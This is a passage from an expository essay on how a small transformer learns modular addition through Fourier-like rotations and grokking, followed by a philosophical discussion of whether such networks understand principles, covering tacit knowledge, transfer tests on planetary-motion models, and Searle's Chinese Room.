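With k = 1, the right answer, 13, scores only 0.0015 higher than 12. Raising k to 14 lowers the score of 12 to 0.71, but 5 and 21 then score 0.998. Each is eight away from 13, and eight steps of 14 positions make 112, one short of a full turn of 113. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency k only rearranges the numbers around the circle, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one.

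Different frequencies have different near misses, so adding them together separates the right answer from the rest. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores for 55 + 71 are as follows, with the totals calculated before rounding:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
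| 13 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 5 or 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 or 110 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 29 and 110, so the correct answer's margin has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41. The real network weights the five frequencies somewhat unequally, but it works on the same principle.

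With a single frequency, the right answer would still score highest, but only by a tiny margin. A network could in principle magnify that margin, but it would need very large weights. The trained network's loss on held-back pairs was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which requires the right answer to score about 16 higher than the closest wrong answers. To get that margin, the network would have to multiply its cosines by roughly 10,000 with one frequency, but only by about 7 with these five.

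### The evidence for this account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed periodic patterns throughout the network. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, to see how the embedding varies as the input goes from 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength in the embedding. The activity of the attention heads and neurons also rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. These patterns are unlikely to have arisen by chance, but finding them doesn't show how the network uses them.

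They therefore checked the individual steps. If the account is right, the neurons' activations should contain cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for each of the five frequencies, where the output stage reads them. The predicted waves accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation there. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 4 accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

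The strongest evidence comes from interventions. The researchers removed parts of the computation, or replaced them with what the account predicted, and measured the loss again:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores reduced the loss by 70%.
- Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.
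- Keeping only what the neurons send along the ten directions for the five sines and five cosines halved the loss. Removing those ten directions and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly.

The improvements matter as much as the damage, because if the network had also relied on another method, removing everything outside the five frequencies should have hurt it. The removed part was mostly noise that slightly interfered with the answers.

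Four more networks of the same design, each starting from different random weights, gave similar results, though each used a different set of three or four frequencies. The method also appeared in two-layer transformers and with the moduli 53 and 109. Later researchers have found networks that do the same task by combining the same kinds of waves differently.

### Three phases of training

Once they knew the final method, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it earlier in training, using two measures. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies from the scores. It stays low if the network has memorised those pairs, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies and removing five has little effect. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it measures how well the rotation method would work by itself.

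The two measures divide the run into three phases:

- Memorising (up to epoch 1,400). Training loss and excluded loss both fell. The network was fitting its training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Training loss and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to depend on rotation for pairs it had already memorised.
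- Clean-up (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The weights shrank sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared, and test loss suddenly dropped.

The jump in test accuracy thus came after the network had formed the circuit for addition. At epoch 9,000 the network would still have done poorly on new sums, although most of the circuit was already there, because the memorised solution interfered too much with its output scores. When the researchers removed everything but the five frequencies, accuracy improved, even though training had not yet removed the memorised solution.

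These measures can be computed only after training, because they depend on knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the jump would come.

### What weight decay does

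Weight decay was much of the reason the network changed its method after it was already getting every training pair right. This setting shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training, so a weight keeps its size only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinkage.

Memorising more pairs requires larger weights, but rotation needs weights of about the same size however many pairs there are. With enough training pairs, rotation can reach the same training loss as memorisation with smaller weights. Weight decay then pushes the network towards rotation, even though both methods answer the training pairs correctly.

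Several of the experiments fit this explanation. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on only 10% or 20% of the table, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised straight away. For addition modulo 53, 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs. Networks trained on that many never generalised with the usual weight decay, but they did when it was five times as strong. For addition modulo 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs, and the network learned the general method immediately.

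The networks grokked only when trained with weight decay or a substitute such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Without these, excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Other researchers have reported grokking without weight decay or any deliberate substitute. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in training had a similar effect in those cases.

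According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues used the idea of two competing solutions in 2023 to predict two new effects, which they then observed. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a smaller set of examples. The other is semi-grokking, in which the late improvement is only partial.

More weight decay isn't always better. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 training runs of a simpler network on addition modulo 23. The runs used many combinations of weight decay and learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Some networks only memorised their training pairs, some grokked, and others learned the pairs and then forgot them. One network that forgot had about ten times the weight decay of one that grokked, although their learning rates also differed.

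Researchers still have not agreed on a general theory of grokking. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists competition between circuits as one of five proposed explanations. Another is based on the size of the initial weights. A network that begins with large weights fits its training set quickly, and weight decay then takes a long time to bring it to a solution that generalises. In one analysis, this delay is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, so halving the strength doubles the delay. The two explanations are compatible, because in both, weight decay slowly removes a solution that fits only the training pairs.

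### Where the waves come from

Weight decay explains why a network might replace memorised answers, but not why it replaces them with waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the fact that waves can represent modular addition doesn't mean training must find them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer so far. It studies a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention layer, that learned addition modulo 23.

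Before training, the random weights of each neuron are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. After training, nearly all of each neuron's strength is in one frequency. He and colleagues call the process a lottery. Let α be the strength of a frequency in the neuron's incoming weights and β its strength in the outgoing weights. Early in training these grow at approximately the rates

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

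where p is the modulus and D measures how badly the incoming and outgoing waves are out of step. A frequency grows fastest when D is near zero, and training also pushes D towards zero. Because the rates depend on α and β themselves, a frequency that gets ahead pulls away from the others. If all the frequencies start with equal strength, the one whose waves are closest to being in step wins.

The outcome therefore depends on the random starting weights. This may be why the five transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained learned different frequencies, although the proof doesn't cover transformers. It assumes very small starting weights, training on the complete table, and neurons that square their totals.

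Squaring is a natural choice here because the square of a sum contains the product that step 2 needs. He and colleagues took a network trained with ordinary neurons and changed what each neuron did with its total. Accuracy stayed at 100% when each neuron output the square of its total, but fell to 4.1%, about what guessing would achieve, when each output its total unchanged.

A single neuron in this network gives a poor answer, with errors that depend on the position of its wave. Across many neurons with evenly spread waves, most of the errors cancel, and He and colleagues compare the result to a majority vote. Two false peaks remain, at double each of the inputs, but the right answer always scores highest. For 4 + 9 modulo 23, the idealised network gives the right answer, 13, a score of 10.5. It gives 4.75 to both 8 and 18, and −1 to everything else.

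He and colleagues also tested how much having several frequencies helps. Using 128 neurons with a fixed total strength, they found an average loss of 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four, and practically zero with all 11.

To study grokking, the researchers trained the network on 75% of the table with weight decay. By step 2,200 it had learned all its training pairs and was right on about 70% of the test pairs. But every test pair it got right was the reverse of a training pair, and it got all the others wrong. The network adds the signals from its two inputs before doing anything else, so it always gives the same answer for 4 + 9 and 9 + 4. It therefore didn't have to learn the basic fact that order doesn't matter in addition.

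Their account of what happened next differs from Nanda and colleagues'. The transformer memorised its pairs without the frequencies it later used, and its weights shrank while the circuit formed. In the smaller network, one frequency was already strongest in each neuron by the end of memorising, and the weights kept growing while weight decay removed the other frequencies. Memorising therefore gave the smaller network a rough version of its final solution rather than a separate one that had to be discarded. Both networks ended up with clean waves, but they differ in design, modulus and amount of training data, so neither account can yet be assumed to hold for grokking in general.

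### How complete the account is

Some details of the transformer remain unexplained. The formulas fit 79 of the 512 neurons less well, and the five cosines don't account for 5% of the variation in the scores. The embedding also contains a sixth frequency that later stages hardly use. Anyone who examined only the embedding would have counted that frequency as part of the method.

The interventions nevertheless show that the network gets its answers by rotation and doesn't need a stored list of sums. Unlike the entries in a table, these answers depend on shared stored positions. Moving the position for 4, for example, would disturb the calculation of all 225 sums that contain a 4. The experiments don't establish whether a network that works this way grasps anything about addition or only carries out a procedure that people can recognise as addition.

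## Whether carrying out a rule amounts to grasping it

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that machines can grasp principles. Their main example is the network that learned addition modulo 113, which they say stopped relying on memorised sums and came to understand the principle that connects them. They are replying to the view that language models only continue text according to how often words occur together, which would make such a model similar to Block's conversation machine, but more flexible.

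### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz assume that understanding is a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what it connects:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can turn up. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
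- State-of-the-world understanding connects things with facts about them, such as Marie Curie with physics. It can also involve keeping up with changes. A small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept a record of the board in its activations, although it had never received the rules or seen a board.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through the rule behind them. It requires a circuit that works out the answers for a whole class of inputs.

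A general circuit is not enough for the top tier. Many language models contain induction heads, which continue repeated sequences: if "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text and "Michael" comes up again, they copy "Jordan". The mechanism works for any words, even random ones, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it connects no facts. The circuit for modular addition does connect facts, namely the sums.

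Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To understand a subject is to grasp how things in it are connected.
2. Anyone who grasps a principle that unifies many facts grasps how those facts are connected.
3. A network grasps such a principle if it replaces its memorised cases with a compact circuit that carries out the principle and gives the right answer in every case.
4. The network that learned addition modulo 113 did this.
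5. Therefore it has principled understanding of addition modulo 113.

They support the conclusion by comparing the circuit with conditions that epistemologists have proposed for explanatory understanding. The circuit unifies the sums, because one procedure produces all of them. It meets the factivity condition, that understanding must rest on truths, because the trigonometric identities behind the rotation method are true. It compresses memorised cases. It also generalises to sums outside the training set, which they take as a sign of the abilities that Hills and Grimm associate with grasping. They add that the circuit has wide scope and that weight decay favoured simplicity, which some writers count towards justification.

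### How far the steps hold

Step 1 is common ground, but it leaves open what grasping is, and the later steps depend on that.

The experiments by Nanda and colleagues mostly support the factual claim in step 4, but "compression" here means that the description of what the network does became shorter. The network itself takes more space to store than the answers, because its layer of 512 neurons has 131,072 weights, about ten for every entry in the full addition table. Describing the memorising stage would require listing thousands of separate pairs, whereas five frequencies and a formula cover nearly everything the finished network does. Beckmann and Queloz cite DeMoss and colleagues (2024), who found that the complexity of networks falls during grokking as they begin to generalise.

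Factivity is too easy to satisfy in this way. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, which works because log(ab) = log a + log b, but the truth of that identity doesn't show that the slide rule has got anything right about logarithms. For a person, the condition applies to what she takes to be true. Someone who explains fire by the release of phlogiston fails it because phlogiston doesn't exist. The network takes nothing to be true about sines and cosines. Its weights have values for which the identities guarantee the right output, and any reliable device depends on some truths in that sense.

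The circuit also unifies less than "principled understanding of modular addition" suggests. It produces every sum, but a grasp of addition includes seeing that subtraction undoes it. The formula for a difference is

cos(w(a−b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb),

which uses the same two products as the formula for cos(w(a+b)) and differs only in a sign. Someone who grasped the connection could subtract almost for free. The network has no use for the connection, since it can only give sums.

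*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that the explanations in Anthropic's research on language models depend on categories and labels that the human interpreters supply. The same objection could apply to the addition network, since "rotation" is the researchers' word. The interventions partly answer this objection. When the researchers replaced most of the neurons with formulas for waves, the network stayed just as accurate, which would be an odd coincidence if the waves existed only in their description. But nothing in the experiments suggests that the network recognised the waves as a way of adding, as the researchers did.

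The tiers also raise a problem. If each tier builds on the one below, a system with principled understanding should also have conceptual understanding, which means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The addition network always receives the number 56 as the same symbol, so it has few different appearances to connect. Either principled understanding doesn't need the lower tiers, or its best example lacks something it needs. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the hierarchy only ranks kinds of understanding by sophistication. It would still be strange for the network to have a principle about numbers but almost no concept of a number.

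### The pocket calculator

The most serious problem is in step 3, which treats carrying out a principle as grasping it. An ordinary electronic adder also carries out a principle. It works in binary, where every digit is 0 or 1. In each column, a small circuit receives one digit from each number and any carry from the previous column. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and it passes on a carry if at least two are. Seven such circuits add 0111100 (60) and 1000110 (70) to get 10000010 (130). Another step subtracts 113, leaving 17.

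The adder has every property that Beckmann and Queloz praise in the network. It produces all the sums with one procedure based on facts about place value, and it needs only a few dozen logic gates, where a table needs thousands of entries. It adds every pair of numbers correctly, including pairs that nobody has added before. Yet few people would say that a calculator understands addition. If it doesn't, a compact, general and correct circuit is not sufficient for grasping a principle.

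Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar objection to their Othello example. An expert could find jet streams in the output of a climate model, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams. They reply that the Othello model's record of the board is easy to read, resembles the board's layout and affects which moves the model makes. This reply doesn't help against the adder, which has the same three features. An engineer can read a carry off a single wire, the columns stand in the same order as the digits, and forcing a carry to 1 changes the answer.

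A defender could reply that the network learned its rule, whereas engineers built the adder's rule into it. Beckmann and Queloz do emphasise the change from rote memorisation. But if someone copies the trained network's weights into a new computer, the copy computes in exactly the same way without ever having learned anything. If understanding a rule requires having learned it, the original understands and the copy does not, and examining their workings could not reveal the difference. Anyone who hopes to find understanding by looking inside a network therefore can't use this reply. The reply also fits people badly, since a pupil whose teacher explains modular addition may understand it better than one who discovers the rule alone.

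Another defence is that understanding comes in degrees, so a calculator might have a little and the network more. This is plausible in general, but the argument then needs a scale on which the network ranks higher. The calculator ranks higher on both standards that the argument supplies, compactness and generality. Its adder is far more compact than the network, and an eight-digit calculator handles a hundred million different numbers, while the network handles 113. A defender could measure understanding by the number of different tasks that use the rule, but the network uses its rule for only one.

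The remaining option is to accept that calculators have a minimal understanding of addition. This is the most consistent of the replies, since nothing in the five steps rules it out, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting. Teachers distinguish a pupil who carries the one because she was told to from a pupil who sees why carrying works. Minimal understanding doesn't capture this difference, since both pupils have it. Saying that a network has minimal understanding just means that it calculates its answers instead of looking them up, which Nanda and colleagues had already established without using the word "understanding".

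### Conforming to a rule, embodying it and using it as a reason

A system conforms to a rule if it behaves as the rule prescribes. A complete table of sums conforms to the rule for addition modulo 113, and a planet conforms to Newton's law of gravitation. A system embodies a rule if part of its workings corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour. The adder and the trained network both embody rules for adding. Someone uses a rule as a reason when she can appeal to it, for example to justify an answer, to find a mistake in someone else's table or to recognise that the rule doesn't cover a problem.

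The experiments on the addition network show that it embodies a rule, but the abilities Hills describes, such as giving the right reason for an answer, belong to someone who can use a rule as a reason. Step 3 of the argument treats embodying a rule as though it were the same as being able to use it as a reason. The network scores every possible answer, which looks a little like checking, but it can't take a proposed answer as input or identify what is wrong with it.

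A system can use a rule as a reason without putting it into words. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) describes the philosopher Gareth Evans's contrast between beliefs and the states that underlie a speaker's command of grammar. The grammatical states are used mainly in particular circumstances, such as forming sentences, while beliefs are available in a much wider range of contexts. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can use the belief to avoid eating it, to warn a friend or to murder an enemy. By this test, a system without language could have something like a reason if the same inner state guided it in many different tasks. The circle of positions in the addition network guides the network in only one task, addition.

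### Tacit knowledge

Embodying a rule is still much more than conforming to it. Martin Davies, a philosopher of mind, gave an account of this middle ground in 1990 under the name "tacit knowledge". He was responding to W. V. Quine's worry that many different sets of grammatical rules fit everything a speaker says, so if she can't state any of them, it is unclear what could make it true that she follows one set rather than another.

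Budding illustrates the worry with a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils. Testing it on a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils could rule out one of these, but the result would only add to the record of behaviour without showing what inside the network produces the answers.

Davies's solution is to look for a causal structure that explains the behaviour. He sets three conditions:

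- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs stand for something.
- Causal systematicity: where a group of inputs and outputs has a common pattern, one mechanism is responsible for the whole group. Davies asks for "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
- Syntactic structure: inputs that belong together share some physical property, which sends them all to the same mechanism.

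Researchers can test the second condition by intervening on the network's computation. If a shared mechanism produces a group of answers, changing that mechanism should change the whole group, whereas changing one entry in a list changes only one answer.

For addition modulo 113, the table fails these conditions because each answer has its own entry. The trained network passes: removing one frequency affects its answers across the full range of sums, and changing the stored position of 4 disturbs all the sums that contain a 4. It also satisfies the condition on syntactic structure, since the symbol for 4 always selects the same row of the embedding. The adder passes too, but it uses a different rule, with a step the network lacks: it subtracts 113 when the total is too large. So the network has tacit knowledge of rotation and merely conforms to the rule "add, then subtract 113 if necessary",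 while the adder has tacit knowledge of that rule and merely conforms to rotation. This answers Quine's worry in this case, because the interventions give evidence for one rule over the many others that fit the same behaviour.

Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in more complex cases. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activation in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". If the patterns share no property, there is no guarantee that the same mechanism will process both. Budding proposes a weaker condition for language models, which represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers. She requires only that related inputs have similar representations and that this similarity leads the model to process them in the same way.

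Her evidence comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's activations so that it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored the activations piece by piece until the right answer came back. This led them to certain middle layers, where they edited the weights so that the model would place the tower in another city. The edited model gave the new location even for rewordings that the edit had not used, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding concludes that the edited part works as a causal common factor for statements about where the tower is, but calls the evidence preliminary.

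She has good reasons for caution. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to rewordings, and sometimes altered other facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other places worked about as well, so restoring activations may not show where a fact is stored. The example is also modest, since a single fact about the Eiffel Tower counts as a rule only in the sense that many differently worded questions have the same answer. The Brandenburg Gate example is more impressive because the edit also changed a neighbouring fact.

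Budding deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. Her conclusion can therefore support Beckmann and Queloz's claim that networks contain more than memorised answers, but it can't show that a network that embodies a principle also grasps it. Davies's conditions don't exclude the adder either.

### Whether a grasped principle must transfer

If grasping a principle means having it available for many purposes, someone who grasps modular addition should be able to apply it to a different modulus. A pupil who understands why 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113 can work out that it is 16 modulo 114, because she only has to change one number. The network has no such number to change. Each of its stored angles is a multiple of 1/113 of a turn, so a different modulus would require new positions for all its inputs and answers. An adder that keeps the modulus in a memory cell would need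 only a new entry in that cell.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested transfer with a model of planetary motion. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict their positions well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that have nothing to do with predicting orbits. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would get beyond Kepler.

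They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network received their positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

The researchers then gave the network a little extra training on a new task, which was to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the network's predictions. Five samples produced five different laws. One was

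F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

in which distance plays no part at all. When a simple statistical method received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

This test is demanding, and it might seem unfair because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so a network that has seen only the path can't work out the full force. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two correct values from each test orbit in the extra training, so the network had to fill in only the effect of distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do carry information about mass. The search then produced a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

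They also ran a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They retrained the network separately on 100 small sets of examples, each with its own made-up quantity that depended on the true masses, positions and velocities. A network that had organised its knowledge around these properties should have given similar outputs for planets in similar states. This network often didn't, and it also often gave similar outputs for planets in different states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it relied on partial rules that fit particular parts of the data.

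The form of the data may partly explain this failure. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any others. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the trained network had only a blurred map of space, in which a circular orbit became a cloud. Without an accurate map, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone their inverse squares.

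Liu and colleagues trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise to make them robust. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 past positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the activations, and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. There is a simple reason why two positions should favour the force. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

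r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that sees nothing but the last two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to work out something close to the acceleration.

These results help Beckmann and Queloz's case by adding a second example of a network that was trained only to predict but came to contain a quantity from the theory behind its data. They also show that what a network learns depends heavily on the set-up. The Kepler-like network, which had the longer view, predicted orbits more accurately than the Newton-like one, so a test of performance alone would rank it higher. Liu and colleagues used probes to read the force from the activations. Unlike Vafa and colleagues, they didn't retrain their networks on forces, so it remains unknown whether a network that contains the right force can use it for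 anything besides predicting the next position.

A transfer test is fair only if the new problem belongs to the subject that the system is supposed to understand. For the addition network, subtraction modulo 113 would be a fair test, but long division would not. Kepler understood the shape and timing of Mars's orbit, even though he didn't understand gravity and couldn't have given the force on Mars. Similarly, the first network's failed force predictions are good evidence that it had no grasp of gravitation, but weaker evidence that it didn't grasp orbits.

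Results also depend on how a test measures transfer. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues' transformer did no better on the inductive bias probe than an untrained one. But when they trained both to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%. Learning to predict moves had helped, although the probe had given little sign of it. Both tests train the network further, which changes its weights. They therefore measure how readily it learns related tasks, whereas a person who has grasped a principle can use it on a new problem straight away.

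Vafa and colleagues came closer to that situation with three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they didn't retrain. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of an unnamed quantity, which was the force, and asked it to predict the remaining values. The models had trained on a great deal of text about physics, but most of their predictions were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. It does show that a model can have read about a law without recognising when to use it.

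### Crystallised and fluid understanding

Beckmann and Queloz accept that the addition network has a limited kind of understanding. Its circuit formed during training and hasn't changed since, so they call its understanding crystallised. A system with fluid understanding could discover a new principle after training, while working on an unfamiliar problem. They borrow the terms from psychology, where crystallised intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems with little relevant experience.

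Beckmann and Queloz's test for fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles introduced by the computer scientist François Chollet. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One such rule is that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that language models typically did worse than people on these puzzles. They think this is a limit on fluid understanding only, and that critics are wrong to infer that the models understand nothing.

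Language models have since become much better at the original puzzles, so the limit needs restating. A newer series, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the pairs of grids with interactive environments that a solver has to figure out by acting in them. People can solve all of them, but the best models scored very low when the series came out in March 2026. Later models have done better.

A high score on such puzzles is evidence that a system can find unfamiliar rules without further training of its weights, but it doesn't show how the system finds them. A system that infers one compact rule could get the same score as one that tries many candidates and keeps whichever fits.

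The defence that understanding comes in degrees lacked a scale, and fluid understanding would provide one, because a calculator can't discover a new rule and some language models apparently can. But the addition network, which can add fewer numbers than the calculator, wouldn't rank above it on this scale, because the network is just as fixed after training.

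## Whether the network's internal states are about anything

Martin Davies's first condition for tacit knowledge was that a system's inputs and outputs stand for something. The addition network met this condition only because people read its symbols as numbers. Inside the network, the symbol for 56 just selects one of 113 rows in a table of weights. If the symbols don't stand for numbers, nothing in the network would be about addition, and it could rotate points round a circle perfectly without understanding addition.

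Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A thought about Paris has it, and so does the word "Paris". The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality.

### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to some researchers' claim that certain programs literally understood short stories. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written the programs to answer questions about the stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can tell that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so, and Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions.

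Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back in response to the ones he receives, identifying every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does, without understanding any of the Chinese.

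The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a short version of Searle's argument. Searle uses "strong AI" to mean the view that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
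3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) gave a more general argument. He uses "syntax" for the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" for what the symbols mean.

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

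Premise 1 is close to a definition, and few people deny premise 2. The story of the room is there to support premise 3.

This argument goes further than Block's. Block's conversation machine had the wrong kind of processing, so a machine with better processing might still understand. Searle holds that the kind of processing makes no difference, because a person could follow any formal procedure without understanding what it was for. The person could work through the addition network's weights by hand. He would receive two unfamiliar signs, do more than 130,000 multiplications for the layer of neurons alone, and hand back a third sign, without ever learning that the signs stood for numbers. If Searle is right, finding the rotation method inside the network is no better evidence of understanding than finding a lookup table.

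Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines, and he allows that some other material might have the same power to produce thought. But he says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing, because "they are not in that line of business". So he would deny that a calculator has even the minimal understanding of addition that some people might grant it.

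### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese, and Searle is only one component of it, like a computer's processor. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

Searle's answer assumes that a person must understand whatever any part of him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several reasons to doubt this. Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole and Block compare the memorised program to a second person in the same head. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?",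 the replies would not describe Searle or draw on his memories.

These objections show that understanding could be present even though Searle lacks it, so the systems reply blocks his argument. But they don't show that understanding is present. Searle complains that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it runs a program and passes Turing's test, and whether this is enough is the point in dispute.

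Defenders of the robot reply concede that a program shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it could see, handle and perhaps cook hamburgers. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad later called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese will go from one unknown symbol to another and never find out what any of them means, unless some symbols connect to something other than symbols.

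Searle replied that cameras would only send more symbols into the room. He could process them and send back symbols that moved the robot's arms without knowing where the symbols came from or what they did. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every causal link is. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which links were the right ones. Searle also pointed out that the robot reply gives up strong AI, since it makes understanding depend on more than the program. This is correct, but someone asking whether a trained network understands doesn't need to defend strong AI.

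### The luminous room and the Chinese gym

In January 1990 *Scientific American* printed Searle's general argument together with a response by two philosophers, Paul and Patricia Churchland. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Their objection is that premise 3 assumes most of what Searle needs to prove, and they construct a parallel argument to show the danger:

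1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are sufficient for it.

The Churchlands compare the Chinese Room to a dark room in which a man waves a magnet. He sees no light, which someone in the 1860s could have taken as evidence against James Clerk Maxwell's proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In fact the man produces electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low for anyone to see, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The Churchlands think the Chinese Room shows the limits of our intuitions about meaning, just as the dark room shows the limits of eyesight.

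Searle answers that the two cases differ. Physicists can explain light by the causal powers of electromagnetic waves, but symbols as such have no causal powers except to bring about the next step when a program runs. He adds that symbols have no meaning of their own. If he got bored in the room, he could read the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock market predictions.

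Searle's point about causal powers holds for a program printed in a book, but a running program is a physical process. David Chalmers makes this objection with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to overlook what happens when someone follows the recipe. Searle's premise 3 is plausible for programs on paper, but he hasn't shown that it holds for the causal processes that programs organise.

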